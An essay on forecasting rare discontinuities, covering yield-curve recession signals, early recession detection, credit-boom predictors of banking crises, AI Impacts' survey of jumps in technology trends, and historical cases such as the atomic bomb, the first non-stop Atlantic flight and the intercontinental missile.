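In *Economic Forecasts with the Yield Curve* (San Francisco Fed, 2018), Michael Bauer and Thomas Mertens describe why an inverted yield curve might signal a recession. During an expansion, the Federal Reserve raises short-term rates. Long-term rates rise with them at first, but stop once investors become pessimistic and expect the Fed to have to cut rates. A flat curve also makes it less profitable for banks to borrow for short periods and lend for long ones, so they may lend less. Bauer and Mertens say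 it is hard to tell which mechanism matters.

One rule predicts a recession within two years whenever the ten-year Treasury yield falls below the one-year yield. It caught all nine American recessions between 1955 and early 2018, with one false alarm, in the mid-1960s. The recessions began 6 to 24 months after the inversion, so the rule was much better at predicting whether a recession would come than when it would start. An accompanying model gives only a 24% chance of recession a year later when the two yields are equal.

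Campbell Harvey, the Duke University professor who identified the yield curve as a recession indicator in the 1980s, says its record is "8 for 8" since 1968, as quoted in investingLive's *Economist who invented the yield curve recession indicator says it different this* (2023). His count starts just after the indicator's false alarm in the mid-1960s.

The indicator's next test came in 2022, when two versions of it disagreed. In April the ten-year yield briefly fell below the two-year yield, the measure that financial professionals prefer. The spread between ten-year and three-month yields, which most academics prefer, was still well above zero. Bauer and Mertens relied on the second measure because it had predicted past recessions more accurately. In the San Francisco Fed's *Current Recession Risk According to the Yield Curve* (2022), published that May, they put the chance of recession a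 year later at about 4% and thought an inversion of that spread was "quite a ways off", but it inverted at the end of October.

The usual pattern implied a recession by late 2024. By May 2023 the ten-year yield was more than 1.8 points below the three-month rate, the widest gap since 1981, according to Xie's *The bond market's favorite recession signal is on the fritz*. The yield curve returned to normal in December 2024. Three years after it inverted there was still no recession, whereas the longest previous wait since the late 1960s had been 22 months. Harvey, who invented the indicator, pointed to huge government spending as a reason. Healthy household and company finances and the boom in AI investment probably also contributed. Harvey had suspected a false signal as early as January 2023.

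Axios' *The yield curve may be wrong when it comes to predicting recession* (2023) reported that economists at Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan had doubts about the yield curve as a recession signal by that February. Others looked for a replacement, and Econbrowser tested the idea that the danger of recession comes when an inverted curve returns to normal. This signal wrongly pointed to a recession in April 2025, and it had also missed the recessions of 1960–61 and 1990–91.

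Since 1955 the yield curve has inverted before all ten American recessions and given two false alarms. That is still a good record, but the tenth success may have been luck, because the curve inverted in 2019 and a pandemic caused the recession of 2020. Bauer and Mertens think a recession might have followed even without the pandemic, but nobody can check this. If 2020 counts as luck, three of the twelve signals failed.

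### Noticing a recession that has already started

A more modest aim is to recognise a recession soon after it begins, which would still be useful because NBER announces recessions so late. But in 2008 the available methods did badly even at this. Michaillat (2025, updated October 2026) reports in *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* that one yield-curve model gave a recession probability of 50% in April 2007 but 0.1% in August 2008, eight months into the recession. Two other models did not signal a recession until January 2009, a month after NBER announced it.

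Data revisions can make recessions hard to detect as they happen. In January 2002 the GDP data showed no clear recession in 2001. By the end of 2002 the revised data showed three consecutive quarters of decline. Michaillat therefore uses the unemployment rate and the job vacancy rate, which change very little after publication.

He also worries that a rule can fit the past perfectly and still fail later. He combined the two series in 95,832 ways and found 1,028 that would have caught all 15 recessions since 1929 without a false alarm. To choose between them, he repeatedly hid the later data and checked which way of selecting a rule worked best on the next episode. Choosing the rule with the earliest first warnings worked worst, which is a reason for caution when judging an indicator by how early it would have called the last crisis.

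Michaillat ran the procedure as if from 1978, using only the data available at each date, and got a first warning before NBER's announcement in all six recessions, by 5.2 months on average. The procedure reached certainty an average of 4.8 months after a recession started, compared with 6.3 for NBER. It also mistook the weak American job market of 2023–24 for a recession. So did the Sahm rule, a popular formula based on rising unemployment, which signaled a recession in 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Recession Risk Is Receding as We Move Into 2026* (2025). *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* (2026) reports that a GDP-based detector put the probability of recession at essentially zero throughout 2022–2025. But GDP models were also among the slowest in 2008, so fewer false alarms may mean later warnings.

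Michaillat's latest version, which now has the 2023–24 episode in its training data, gave a probability of 0% for August 2026.

Richer data have not solved the forecasting problem either. *Words Matter* (2025) tests whether the tone of company documents helps forecast bad outcomes for growth. Forecast errors were much larger than usual in the recession quarters of 2001, 2008–09 and 2020. The text-based model had an error score of 13.0, against 14.7 for a rival model based on financial conditions, but chance could explain the difference.

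### Credit booms and banking crises

Banking crises have a reputation for being even less predictable than recessions. Hank Paulson, the US Treasury secretary in 2008, called them "unpredictable in terms of cause, timing, or the severity when they hit". An older view, associated with the economists Hyman Minsky and Charles Kindleberger, holds that crises grow out of booms in which people borrow heavily to buy assets whose prices keep rising.

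In *Predictable Financial Crises*, Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022) tested the two views on 42 countries between 1950 and 2016. Two of the four economists, Greenwood and Andrei Shleifer, also worked on the run-up study. They dated crises using a list that requires either a panic, with severe withdrawals of short-term funding from banks, or a fall of more than 30% in bank shares together with widespread bank failures. Their sample includes 50 of these crises, and a country had about a 4% chance of entering one in any given year.

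Credit growth alone was a weak guide to crises. When total private debt grew unusually fast (by one standard deviation), the chance of a crisis within three years rose by only 5.3 percentage points. Debt and asset prices together were far more informative. A country was in the "red zone" if its three-year growth in debt relative to GDP was in the top fifth of all cases and its three-year growth in asset prices was in the top third. For businesses, this meant debt growth above 9% of GDP and a rise in share prices of more than 30% after inflation. For households, it meant debt growth above 7.6% of GDP and a rise in house prices of more than 13.5%.

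| Growth over the past three years | Crisis within three years, business debt and share prices | Crisis within three years, household debt and house prices |
|---|---|---|
| Debt and prices both in the middle group | 8% | 3% |
| Prices in the top third, debt in the middle fifth | 11% | 1% |
| Debt in the top fifth, prices in the middle third | 19% | 13% |
| Both at the top (red zone) | 45% | 37% |

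Soaring prices without much borrowing were not especially dangerous for banks, which may be relevant to any boom that companies pay for out of profits. After a business red-zone year, the chance of a crisis was 13% within one year, 27% within two and 45% within three, and it hardly rose after that. No country in the sample had a severe recession (output down by at least 2%) in the year after a business red-zone signal, but 40% had one within four years. Growth forecasts that look only a year or so ahead are poorly suited to detecting this delayed risk.

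Of the 75 business red-zone warnings, 41 were false alarms, and the red zone also missed many crises. A looser rule can catch more crises but gives more false alarms. One such rule, the "yellow zone", requires only that debt growth be in the top 40% and price growth in the top two thirds.

| Warning rule | Country-years with a warning | Warnings followed by a crisis within three years | Crises caught |
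|---|---|---|---|
| Business and household red zones together | 19 | 79% | 7 of 44 |
| Business red zone | 75 | 45% | 20 of 50 |
| Household red zone | 114 | 37% | 21 of 44 |
| Either red zone | 170 | 36% | 32 of 50 |
| Either yellow zone | 515 | 20% | 41 of 50 |

Seven of the nine crises that even the yellow zone missed came soon after an earlier crisis, before credit and prices had time to boom again.

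The red zone can warn of a crisis years ahead, but it doesn't show when the crisis will start. The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006, and its crisis began in 2007. A regulator who took the first signal seriously would have waited five years, probably under growing pressure from banks to admit a mistake. Adding the share of other countries in the red zone improves the predictions, since crises spread across borders. With that addition, the estimated probability of a US crisis rose from 31% in 2002 to 51% in 2006. Germany had no boom of its own, yet its estimated probability was 37% in 2007, a year before its crisis.

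About 12% of country-years come within three years before a crisis. A forecaster who gave a 45% chance of a crisis within three years after a business red-zone year, and about 10% otherwise, would have a Brier score of roughly 0.099, against 0.106 for always saying 12%. The improvement is only about 7% because red-zone years are rare and most crises in the sample came without one.

Greenwood and colleagues also set the thresholds using the whole sample, including years that a forecaster at the time had not yet seen. When they used only past data, the extra risk in the red zone fell from 38 to 34 percentage points for businesses and from 30 to 24 for households. The household signal has also weakened somewhat since the 1990s. The pattern remains despite these reductions, and excluding the 2008 crisis barely changed it for businesses.

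Newer work is divided on which variables matter. *Grouped fixed effects regularization for binary choice models* (2025) is mainly a statistical methods paper, but it tests its method on 990 observations that include 69 banking crises. It finds GDP growth and the ratio of the money supply to foreign reserves significant, but not credit growth, which it also included. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because the model leaves out asset prices, and credit growth alone did poorly in the red-zone study too.

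*Failing Banks* (2025) studies individual American banks, using records that start in 1863. Its model predicts failures from signs of trouble such as weak solvency, reliance on less stable funding and rapid growth in assets. For each year, the researchers estimated the model using only earlier years, then averaged its predictions over all banks. The predicted failure rate tracked the actual one closely, including the spikes during systemic crises. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to past data, and it suggests that supervisors can see much of a banking crisis building up in banks' accounts before it happens.

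Whether a 45% chance of a crisis justifies action depends on what the action costs. Greenwood and colleagues found that countries with false alarms grew at about their normal pace over the next three years, while those with a crisis ended up 5 to 7 points behind. In their example, stricter rules for banks make a crisis 30% less severe but cost 1% of GDP a year for two years if no crisis was coming, and a crisis costs 150% of a year's GDP in the long run. The regulator should then act once the three-year probability of a crisis passes 31%, as it does in both red zones. Doing nothing would make sense only if the rules made a crisis less than about 2% milder. The 30% is an assumption, and they acknowledge that nobody has rigorous estimates of how much such measures soften a crisis.

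## How often technology trends jump: 37 histories

Past banking crises give a base rate for the next one, and AI Impacts spent about five years collecting historical jumps in technology for the same purpose. Katja Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, summarises the results for 37 trends, from the height of the tallest building to the strength of chess programs. (Her introduction mentions 37 trends but her counts use 38, as do the figures below.)

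### Measuring a jump in years

The researchers collected around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. Many came from answers to questions on Facebook and Quora or from a bounty on the group's website, and others from searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. The researchers did not finish investigating about fifty of the suggestions. For the rest, they looked for a measure with usable data and listed the record at each date.

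At each new record, a researcher judged what the trend had looked like until then. It could be a straight line or an exponential, meaning growth by a steady percentage, and it could start at the first record or at a later change of pace. As AI Impacts (2019) explains, the past rate is simply the average progress between the first and last points of that period. For a straight line, the size of the jump is

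Jump in years = (new record − old record) / past rate − years since the old record

The 140-year jump in superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, is a good example. The trend tracks the highest temperature, in kelvin (K), at which any known material superconducts. Most of the data come from AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*.

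| Step | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Past rate | From 4.2 K in 1911 to 35 K in 1986 | 30.8 K in 75 years, or 0.41 K a year |
| New progress | From 35 K in 1986 to 93 K in 1987 | 58 K |
| Progress in years | 58 / 0.41 | about 141 years |
| Less the time that passed | 141 − 1 | 140 years |

Later in 1987 another material reached 105 K, a gain of 12 K. At the old rate, that would have equalled 29 years of progress, but it counts as a jump of only 10 years because the 93 K record had apparently raised the average rate since 1911 to about 1.2 K a year.

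Subtracting the years that passed also means that a trend can stand still for a century and then catch up all at once without counting as a jump. The project counted jumps of at least ten years and labelled those of at least a hundred "large". It called a jump "robust" if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from an established trend.

### Ten events worth more than a century each

The 38 trends had 88 jumps of at least ten years. Of these, 39 were large, and only 14 of the large ones were robust. Those 14 came from ten events, since one event can set records on several measures.

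| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
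| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power of an explosive for its weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
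| Superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. Averaging the trends' individual rates gives about 0.1% per year, or roughly a 1% chance that a trend has such a jump in any decade. Pooling all the years of all the trends gives a lower rate, about 0.02% per year, because a few trends cover thousands of years with hardly any data.

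Anyone who forecast "no jump next year" for these trends would have been right at least 99.9% of the time. But large, robust jumps accounted for an average of 14% of a trend's total progress, and 38% in the trends that had at least one.

Even jumps this rare can matter because each is so big. If a trend has one jump in a thousand years, worth 160 years of progress, it makes 1,160 years' worth of progress in that time, and 14% of it comes from the jump. A planner who ignores jumps will be right in almost every year but will miss that 14% in the long run.

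Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. She expected errors in the details, but said she would be surprised if the list of ten gained or lost more than three entries.

### Famous inventions that hardly moved the trend

Many inventions with a revolutionary reputation produced no robust jump on the measures the project checked.

- **The printing press.** Book production in Western Europe began to double every 43 years instead of every 104, which is a trend break. Book prices fell sharply, but they had apparently fallen about as much shortly before, when paper replaced parchment.
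- **Eli Whitney's cotton gin (1793).** This machine for removing seeds from cotton was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead in output per worker, but the data are poor. Two obscure gins, from 1747 and 1788, seem to have brought much larger gains. American cotton production was growing just as fast before Whitney as after.
- **Penicillin.** American deaths from syphilis fell fastest slightly before the drug could have been in wide use. An earlier drug seems to have worked almost as well, although it was terrible to take.
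- **Breech-loading rifles.** Other guns of the time could already fire about as fast.
- **Radio and optical fibre.** Neither brought a jump in the speed or capacity of long-distance communication.
- **AlexNet.** This neural network won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped start the present AI boom, but it was only a few years ahead of a trend that was itself only two years long.

Chess programs improved so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of trend stands out. Chess and image recognition were the only AI trends in the project, so their smoothness is weak evidence about AI in general. Nuclear weapons were the largest jump in the table, but they were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect.

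An invention's fame is therefore a poor guide to whether progress jumped. The invention may also have mattered for something the project didn't measure. For example, penicillin's main advantage may have been that patients could tolerate it, and nobody had a data series for tolerability.

### Where jumps were common

The chance of a jump depended heavily on what was being measured. This breakdown from AI Impacts counts all 88 jumps, including those that were not robust.

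| Kind of measure | Trends | Trends with a jump | Jumps per trend | Large jumps per trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product, such as ship size | 16 | 81% | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Technical feature, such as light intensity | 8 | 50% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Main purpose of a product, such as cotton ginned per day | 6 | 33% | 0.3 | 0 |
| Everything else | 8 | 13% | 0.6 | 0.5 |

A feature is something good about a product that isn't the main reason for making it. Builders usually trade features off against cost and convenience, so the record for a feature may be far below what is possible until someone ignores the trade-off. The Paris Gun, which shelled Paris from about 75 miles away, sent shells 25 miles up when the previous record was about one mile. It was a poor weapon with a small payload, built to frighten Parisians. Such a gun may have been possible for some time without being worth building.

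Trends in the size of objects were especially erratic, with more than five jumps per trend. Measures of speed across the Atlantic were also prone to jumps, and Grace suggests that a threshold explains some of them. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could manage about 30 mph, roughly the speed of the fastest ocean liners. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But planes couldn't fly the 1,600 miles or so until 1919, when they were about four times as fast as the best liner, so sixteen years of steady improvement showed up in the transatlantic record all at once. Ballistic missiles caused a similar jump in 1957, and someone watching rocket speeds could plausibly have seen it coming.

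Trends without a consistent shape also jumped more often. All ten of the trends that looked linear at some times and exponential at others had jumps, compared with about half of the twenty with a steady shape. This is partly a result of the method, because an irregular series will often be far from any line drawn through its past.

Most of the jumps came after 1800, when the data are better and progress was faster. But the rate has not obviously risen since then, and seven of the nine robust jumps after 1900 had happened by 1960.

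Measuring jumps in years of progress may explain some of this. If a measure doubles every two years, a ten-year jump is a 32-fold improvement, and a hundred-year jump is an improvement by a factor of about a quadrillion. Fast-moving fields can therefore hardly ever have a "large" jump by this definition. In a field that doubles every year, a three-year jump would be a sudden eightfold gain, which could matter a great deal to companies and governments but would fall well below the project's ten-year minimum.

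### Jumps and changes of pace

Grace's most useful finding for forecasters may be that jumps are linked to how fast a technology improves afterward. The rate of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 a sharp change coincided with a jump.

Of the 20 trends with at least one jump, 14 (70%) had a sharp change of pace at a jump, while at most one of the 18 trends without a jump changed pace sharply. Many trends had several jumps and only one change of pace, so this doesn't mean that any given jump has a 70% chance of starting a faster period. Grace calls the link a quick observation that somebody should check before relying on it.

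Part of the link could come from sparse data. Suppose a measure has been gaining 2 units a year, then speeds up to 6 a year without any jump, and is recorded only once every ten years. The next record is 60 units higher, which would have taken thirty years at the old rate. Since ten years have passed, the method counts this as a 20-year jump, even though it is only a trend break.

Some changes of pace were too large for this explanation. The airspeed record for planes was rising by 16 mph a year until 1956, when a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, beat it by as much as 19 years of progress at that rate. The record then rose by 129 mph a year. The brightness of the brightest artificial light grew by about 0.5% a year before 1943, when researchers measured the flash of exploding argon. Over the next 65 years it grew by an average of 90% a year, mostly because of lasers.

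Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, suggests that the first version of a new technology almost always has very little practical value and that improvement is then very quick, though he has not rigorously checked how widely this holds. For example, the first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship, and the cable failed after about a month.

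But a jump can also come before a long standstill. The Pyramid of Djoser was the first of five record-breaking pyramids in about a century, which took the record from 13 metres to 146.5. Nothing taller went up for nearly four thousand years. The superconductor temperature record rose above 130 K between 1986 and 1993. At ordinary pressure, it then stayed at about 133 K for more than 30 years, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures*.

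*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) found a similar pattern in ordinary products. It compared a "Step And Wait" model with eight others on 25 technologies in six markets. Most of the technologies improved in steps, large or small, separated by periods with no improvement (AIwire, 2013). The Step And Wait model tracked this better than smooth curves such as Moore's law, the rule that computer chips double in capacity about every two years.

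Sood and colleagues also found that technologies with long waits continue to improve in large steps, so forecasters can use a technology's history to judge roughly how jumpy it is. But many of these steps are far too small to count as jumps in AI Impacts' sense, so the study can't confirm the rate of 0.1% a year.

### The Great Eastern and the choice of curve

The *Great Eastern* is an example of how much a jump's size can depend on the curve a researcher fits to past data. Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed this enormous iron steamship to carry passengers to the Far East, but there was never enough demand. It ran at a loss for years before its owners sold it for use as a cable ship. It then laid the second transatlantic telegraph cable, so it was involved in two of the ten events.

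AI Impacts had no long record of the world's largest ships, so its *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) uses the Royal Navy's largest warships as a stand-in. That seems reasonable, because in 1855 the world's largest ship was only about 4% bigger than the largest of these warships. The largest warship grew from 1,522 tons in 1637 to 3,853 tons in 1855, or 0.43% a year. The *Great Eastern*, three years later, measured 22,990 tons, about six times as much. Growing that much at 0.43% a year takes 419 years. Subtracting the three years that had passed puts the ship 416 years ahead of the trend, which is the figure AI Impacts gives.

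But the warships grew faster later in that period. From 1804, where the exponential fit begins, growth averaged 0.82% a year. At that rate, the same data and the same kind of curve give the ship a lead of only about 214 years.

The *Great Eastern*'s jump is much smaller still when measured against a different curve. The warship data fit a hyperbola rather well. A hyperbola of this kind grows faster and faster until it reaches infinity at a fixed date, here about 1869. On this curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 years early by tonnage and 13 by weight, and the eleven jumps the project had found in warship tonnage disappear. Even an infinitely large ship launched in 1858 would have been only 11 years early.

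Neither figure describes what happened well. The exponential fits the data badly, and the hyperbola predicted ships of unlimited size within about a decade, when in fact shipbuilders took about forty years to surpass the *Great Eastern* on many measures. A forecaster in 1857 would have had little reason to trust either curve. Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* uses length instead and does not extrapolate. At 211 metres, the *Great Eastern* was nearly twice as long as the ships before it, and no ship was longer until 1899, which suggests a lead of about 41 years. That figure is easier to defend, though nobody could have calculated it before 1899.

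Sempere found the same problem in records for travelling around the world. The size of each jump depends on whether progress is measured in days saved or as a percentage cut in travel time.

| New record | Jump, counting days saved | Jump, counting percentage cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 1586 | 203 years | 240 years |
| 1870 | 740 years | 1,986 years |
| 1931, first by plane | 11 years | 40.5 years |
| 1961, Yuri Gagarin's space flight | 1 year | 27.5 years |

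Both methods show that the 1870 record was a huge jump. Gagarin's flight was almost exactly on trend by one method and nearly three decades early by the other. The project counted only 20 of its 88 jumps as robust because of similar doubts. One of the jumps it rejected was a balloon flight that appeared to be more than 1,600 years early.

### Fifty technologies from Wikipedia

AI Impacts went looking for jumps, so its rates can't represent technology in general. The researchers call them a loose upper bound, though they may have missed some jumps because they studied certain trends for only a limited period. Choosing technologies without regard to jumps, then counting how many had one, would avoid the selection bias.

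Sempere (2020), *Added techprior database*, looked for jumps in the histories of fifty technologies from a Wikipedia list, including ceramics, condoms, radar and roller coasters. He read mostly the Wikipedia entry for each one and used his own judgment. He found a plausible jump in 19 of them, a possible one in 13 and probably none in 18. He rated 12 of the jumps as big, or 24% of the fifty technologies, including those in aviation, printing, aluminium, radar and the polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA.

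He then guessed that a third of the big jumps would pass AI Impacts' test for large, robust ones, which would be four technologies out of fifty, or 8%. The technologies with big jumps took an average of 88 years to jump, counting from 1750 or from the start of the technology if that was later (he left out printing, which jumped around 1450). He therefore estimated that a technology that will jump at some point has about a 1% chance of doing so each year, and that one chosen at random has about a 0.1% chance.

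That matches the AI Impacts figure, but one of the two numbers behind it is a guess, and the other comes from only 11 technologies.

AI Impacts had also studied eight of the fifty technologies, which allows a small check on the guess. Sempere had rated seven of the eight as plausible big jumps, and AI Impacts found a jump in three of those seven, all of them large and robust. That is roughly consistent with the guess of a third, though with so few cases almost any share between a tenth and three quarters would be believable.

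The entries also differ in scope. "Robotics" covers many separate technologies, while "condoms" covers roughly one. Broad entries have more chances to include a jump, so a member of the AI Impacts team argued that the rate of jumps for a single narrow technology must be lower. But when Sempere split his list into broad and narrow entries, 24% of each group had big jumps.

Some of his ratings are disputable too. For example, he thought the transistor might have jumped in 1959 with the invention of the type now used in computer chips, but the amount of computing a dollar could buy was improving at almost the same rate before and after.

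For AI, Sempere raised his estimate of the chance of a large, robust jump at some point to about 30%, partly because he thought GPT-3, a language model released that year, might itself have been a jump. Others replied, with some justification, that OpenAI had spent more money to go further along a trend it had already measured. Researchers knew roughly how much better language models became at predicting text as they grew, and GPT-3 did about as well as that trend implied.

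Another critic accepted 24% as a reasonable chance of a big jump at some time in a field's history, but thought a jump at one particular moment, such as when AI reaches human level, was much less likely. The critic also argued that jumps are rarer where many people are working hard to improve the measure, because they have found most of the easy gains. Few people were trying to build aeroplanes before the Wright brothers, whereas AI has had large budgets for years. AI Impacts' data give this argument some support. Measures close to a product's main purpose, which presumably get the most effort, had the fewest jumps per trend, and none was large, but there were only six such trends.

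## Four jumps and who saw them coming

If a trend has a 0.1% chance of a large jump in any year, the safest forecast is "no jump". But that average combines years when nobody had reason to expect a jump with years when engineers were openly racing to produce one. Four of AI Impacts' ten events have good enough records to tell which kind of year they happened in. The table shows what a well-informed person could have known before each one.

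| Jump | Ten years before | Three years before | One year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, July 1945 | Physicists knew of the neutron but not of fission | Britain and the United States had secret bomb projects | American plants were making bomb material, also in secret |
| Non-stop Atlantic flight, June 1919 | The first plane was about to cross the English Channel | Bombers were improving, but the war had put a prize for the crossing on hold | The type of bomber that made the flight was already flying |
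| Intercontinental missile, August 1957 | The best rocket had flown about 320 km | The US Air Force had just made the missile a priority | American and Soviet missiles were about a year from their first flights |
| Superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | The record was below 30 K | The record was still below 30 K | A new kind of ceramic had reached 35 K |

### The atomic bomb

Scientists knew roughly how much energy atoms held long before they knew whether anyone could release it. By about 1915 the British chemist Frederick Soddy was saying that radioactive elements gave off nearly a million times as much energy as people had ever got from the same weight of matter. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) collects four decades of forecasts about atomic energy. In 1903 newspapers claimed that an ounce of radium could drive a car around the world. But radium releases its energy over thousands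 of years, and nobody could speed up the release.

Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, spoke to the British Association in September 1933, after thirty years of false alarms. He said that anyone who expected useful atomic energy from the methods then available was "talking moonshine". His laboratory had split lithium nuclei with fast protons the year before, and each split released about 17 million electron volts. But only one proton in a hundred million hit its target, so even with weak protons of 20,000 electron volts, the process used more than 100,000 times as much energy as it released.

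Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Germany, was in London when he read about the speech, and he looked for a way around the problem. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If an element released two neutrons for each one it absorbed, a single neutron would lead to two, then four, and so on. After about 80 doublings there would be enough to split every atom in half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard applied for a patent on this chain reaction in 1934 and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

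Szilard was right about the mechanism, but he first bet on beryllium and then hoped for indium, and neither worked. In late December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty asking it to withdraw the patent. That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, which is little more than half as heavy. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two, a process Frisch named fission. A month after sending his letter, Szilard cabled London to ignore it.

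Most of the famous physicists who spoke on the subject in those years leaned toward Rutherford's view. According to a December 1934 newspaper headline, Albert Einstein called the effort "fruitless". In January 1936 Niels Bohr said that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more distant the goal seemed. But Frédéric Joliot-Curie predicted explosive chain reactions in his 1935 Nobel lecture, though he gave no date. The best forecast was probably Soviet physicist Lev Landau's, because it identified a specific discovery to watch for. He said in 1934 that the problem would be solved if somebody found a reaction that neutrons start and that releases more neutrons, though he couldn't say whether such a reaction existed.

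Nobody could have predicted the date of the discovery itself. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had been firing neutrons at uranium since 1934 and had almost certainly split it without noticing, so the news might easily have come four years earlier. Rutherford's remark would even have been right as a ten-year forecast, with nearly two years to spare.

Opinion changed quickly after January 1939 but remained divided. By April, teams in Paris and New York had found that each fission released between 2 and 3.5 neutrons. But slow neutrons split mainly uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. Bohr thought it preposterous to expect anyone to separate enough of it, and said that a bomb would take "the entire efforts of a country". Szilard expected a bomb to be too heavy for a plane but easy to carry by boat. William Laurence of the New York Times wrote that a tiny amount of uranium-235 would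 blow a hole 100 miles wide. That autumn Henry Tizard, the British government's chief scientific adviser, didn't believe that anyone could build a bomb.

The forecast that changed minds came from Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees working in Birmingham. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, asked what would happen in a lump of pure uranium-235. In a small lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface to keep the reaction going. In a large enough one, each generation of neutrons outnumbers the last. They estimated the radius at which the two effects balance in three steps:

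1. A neutron travels about 2.6 cm through the metal before it hits a nucleus.
2. The critical radius is 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 cm.
3. A sphere of that radius weighs about 600 grams, so a bomb might need about a kilogram.

The true critical mass is about 46 kg, according to Reed (2025) in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*. Frisch and Peierls went wrong at the first step, because nobody had measured how easily fast neutrons split pure uranium-235. *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) finds that they assumed a likelihood of fission twenty times the value known in 1940. They also ignored the scattering of neutrons. With the known value, their formula would have given a sphere twenty times as wide and 8,000 times as heavy, or nearly five tonnes. The true mass lies in between, and a bomb of about 46 kg is still practical, so they were right that a bomb could be built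 even though their estimate was far too low.

Frisch and Peierls put the explosion at about 1,000 tons of dynamite, enough to destroy the centre of a big city. The Hiroshima bomb was equivalent to about 15,000 tons of TNT. They gave no date, but they estimated that 100,000 separation tubes would produce 100 grams of nearly pure uranium-235 a day. At that rate, producing the uranium for their one-kilogram bomb would take ten days, and producing 46 kg would take about fifteen months.

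The first test, Trinity, came on 16 July 1945, six and a half years after the news of fission. Bohr was half right, because the project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, as Grace notes. American physicists first succeeded in withholding their results in mid-1940, so outsiders had little new published evidence just as the bomb became more likely.

### The first non-stop Atlantic flight

People had much less to argue about before John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew from Newfoundland to Ireland in June 1919. They knew that the narrowest crossing was about 1,600 miles and could see that planes were flying farther every year. According to Skift's *The Battle for the Future of Airlines Is Still Being Fought* (2017), the Daily Mail, a British newspaper, had the idea of promoting an Atlantic flight in 1913, and it offered a large cash prize. The First World War suspended the contest, and several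 teams prepared to fly after the war.

Speed didn't affect the transatlantic record until planes could fly the whole distance, so a forecaster could have estimated the date of the jump by extrapolating range alone.

If planes can fly 100 miles and their range doubles every two years, they will reach 1,600 miles after four doublings, or eight years. If the true starting range is 200 miles, the forecast is off by only two years. If range actually doubles every three years, reaching 1,600 miles takes twelve years instead of eight. Such errors are large for an investor but small for a shipping company judging whether its next liner will face competition from planes.

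The prize is the best evidence that people expected the flight, but it doesn't show how accurately anyone could have predicted its date. That is hard to judge even now, because the war stopped the contest for more than four years, while wartime spending paid for the bombers, one of which Alcock and Brown modified for the crossing.

The size of the jump depended on its date. Alcock and Brown averaged 106 knots (about 120 mph) in 1919, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* (2019), so the speed of planes had doubled roughly every eight years since the Wright brothers. If planes had gained the necessary range in 1911, they would have been about twice as fast as the ships instead of four times, and by 1927 they might have been eight times as fast. A forecaster who had the date roughly right could therefore have got the size roughly right.

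### The intercontinental missile

By the end of 1945, the main technologies needed for an intercontinental missile were known. Germany's V-2 rocket had carried a one-tonne warhead 320 km, and no defence could stop it after launch. According to Gainor's *United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile* (2011), some American officers were thinking about missiles with nuclear warheads within hours of the bombing of Hiroshima. A report that year by Theodore von Kármán, who led the Army Air Forces' scientific advisory group, included a figure of a rocket with a 6,000-mile range.

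Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime research, told a Senate committee in December 1945 that nobody knew how to send an atomic bomb 3,000 miles by rocket and hit a city, and that it would remain impossible for many years. The Soviet R-7 flew an intercontinental distance less than twelve years later. Because Bush gave no date, whether his forecast was wrong depends on how long "many years" is. He was certainly wrong to suggest that people could leave the idea out of their thinking.

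The size of this jump was easier to predict than its date, because of how a ballistic missile flies. It burns its fuel in the first few minutes and then coasts like a thrown stone. Ignoring the air and the curve of the Earth, a stone thrown upward at 45 degrees, the best angle for distance, lands at a distance of

R = v² / g

where v is the launch speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. Going farther therefore requires going faster, which isn't true of a plane. The horizontal speed is about 71% of the launch speed.

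| Distance | Launch speed needed | Horizontal speed |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 km | 0.21 km/s | 288 knots |
| 320 km (the V-2's range) | 1.8 km/s | about 2,400 knots |
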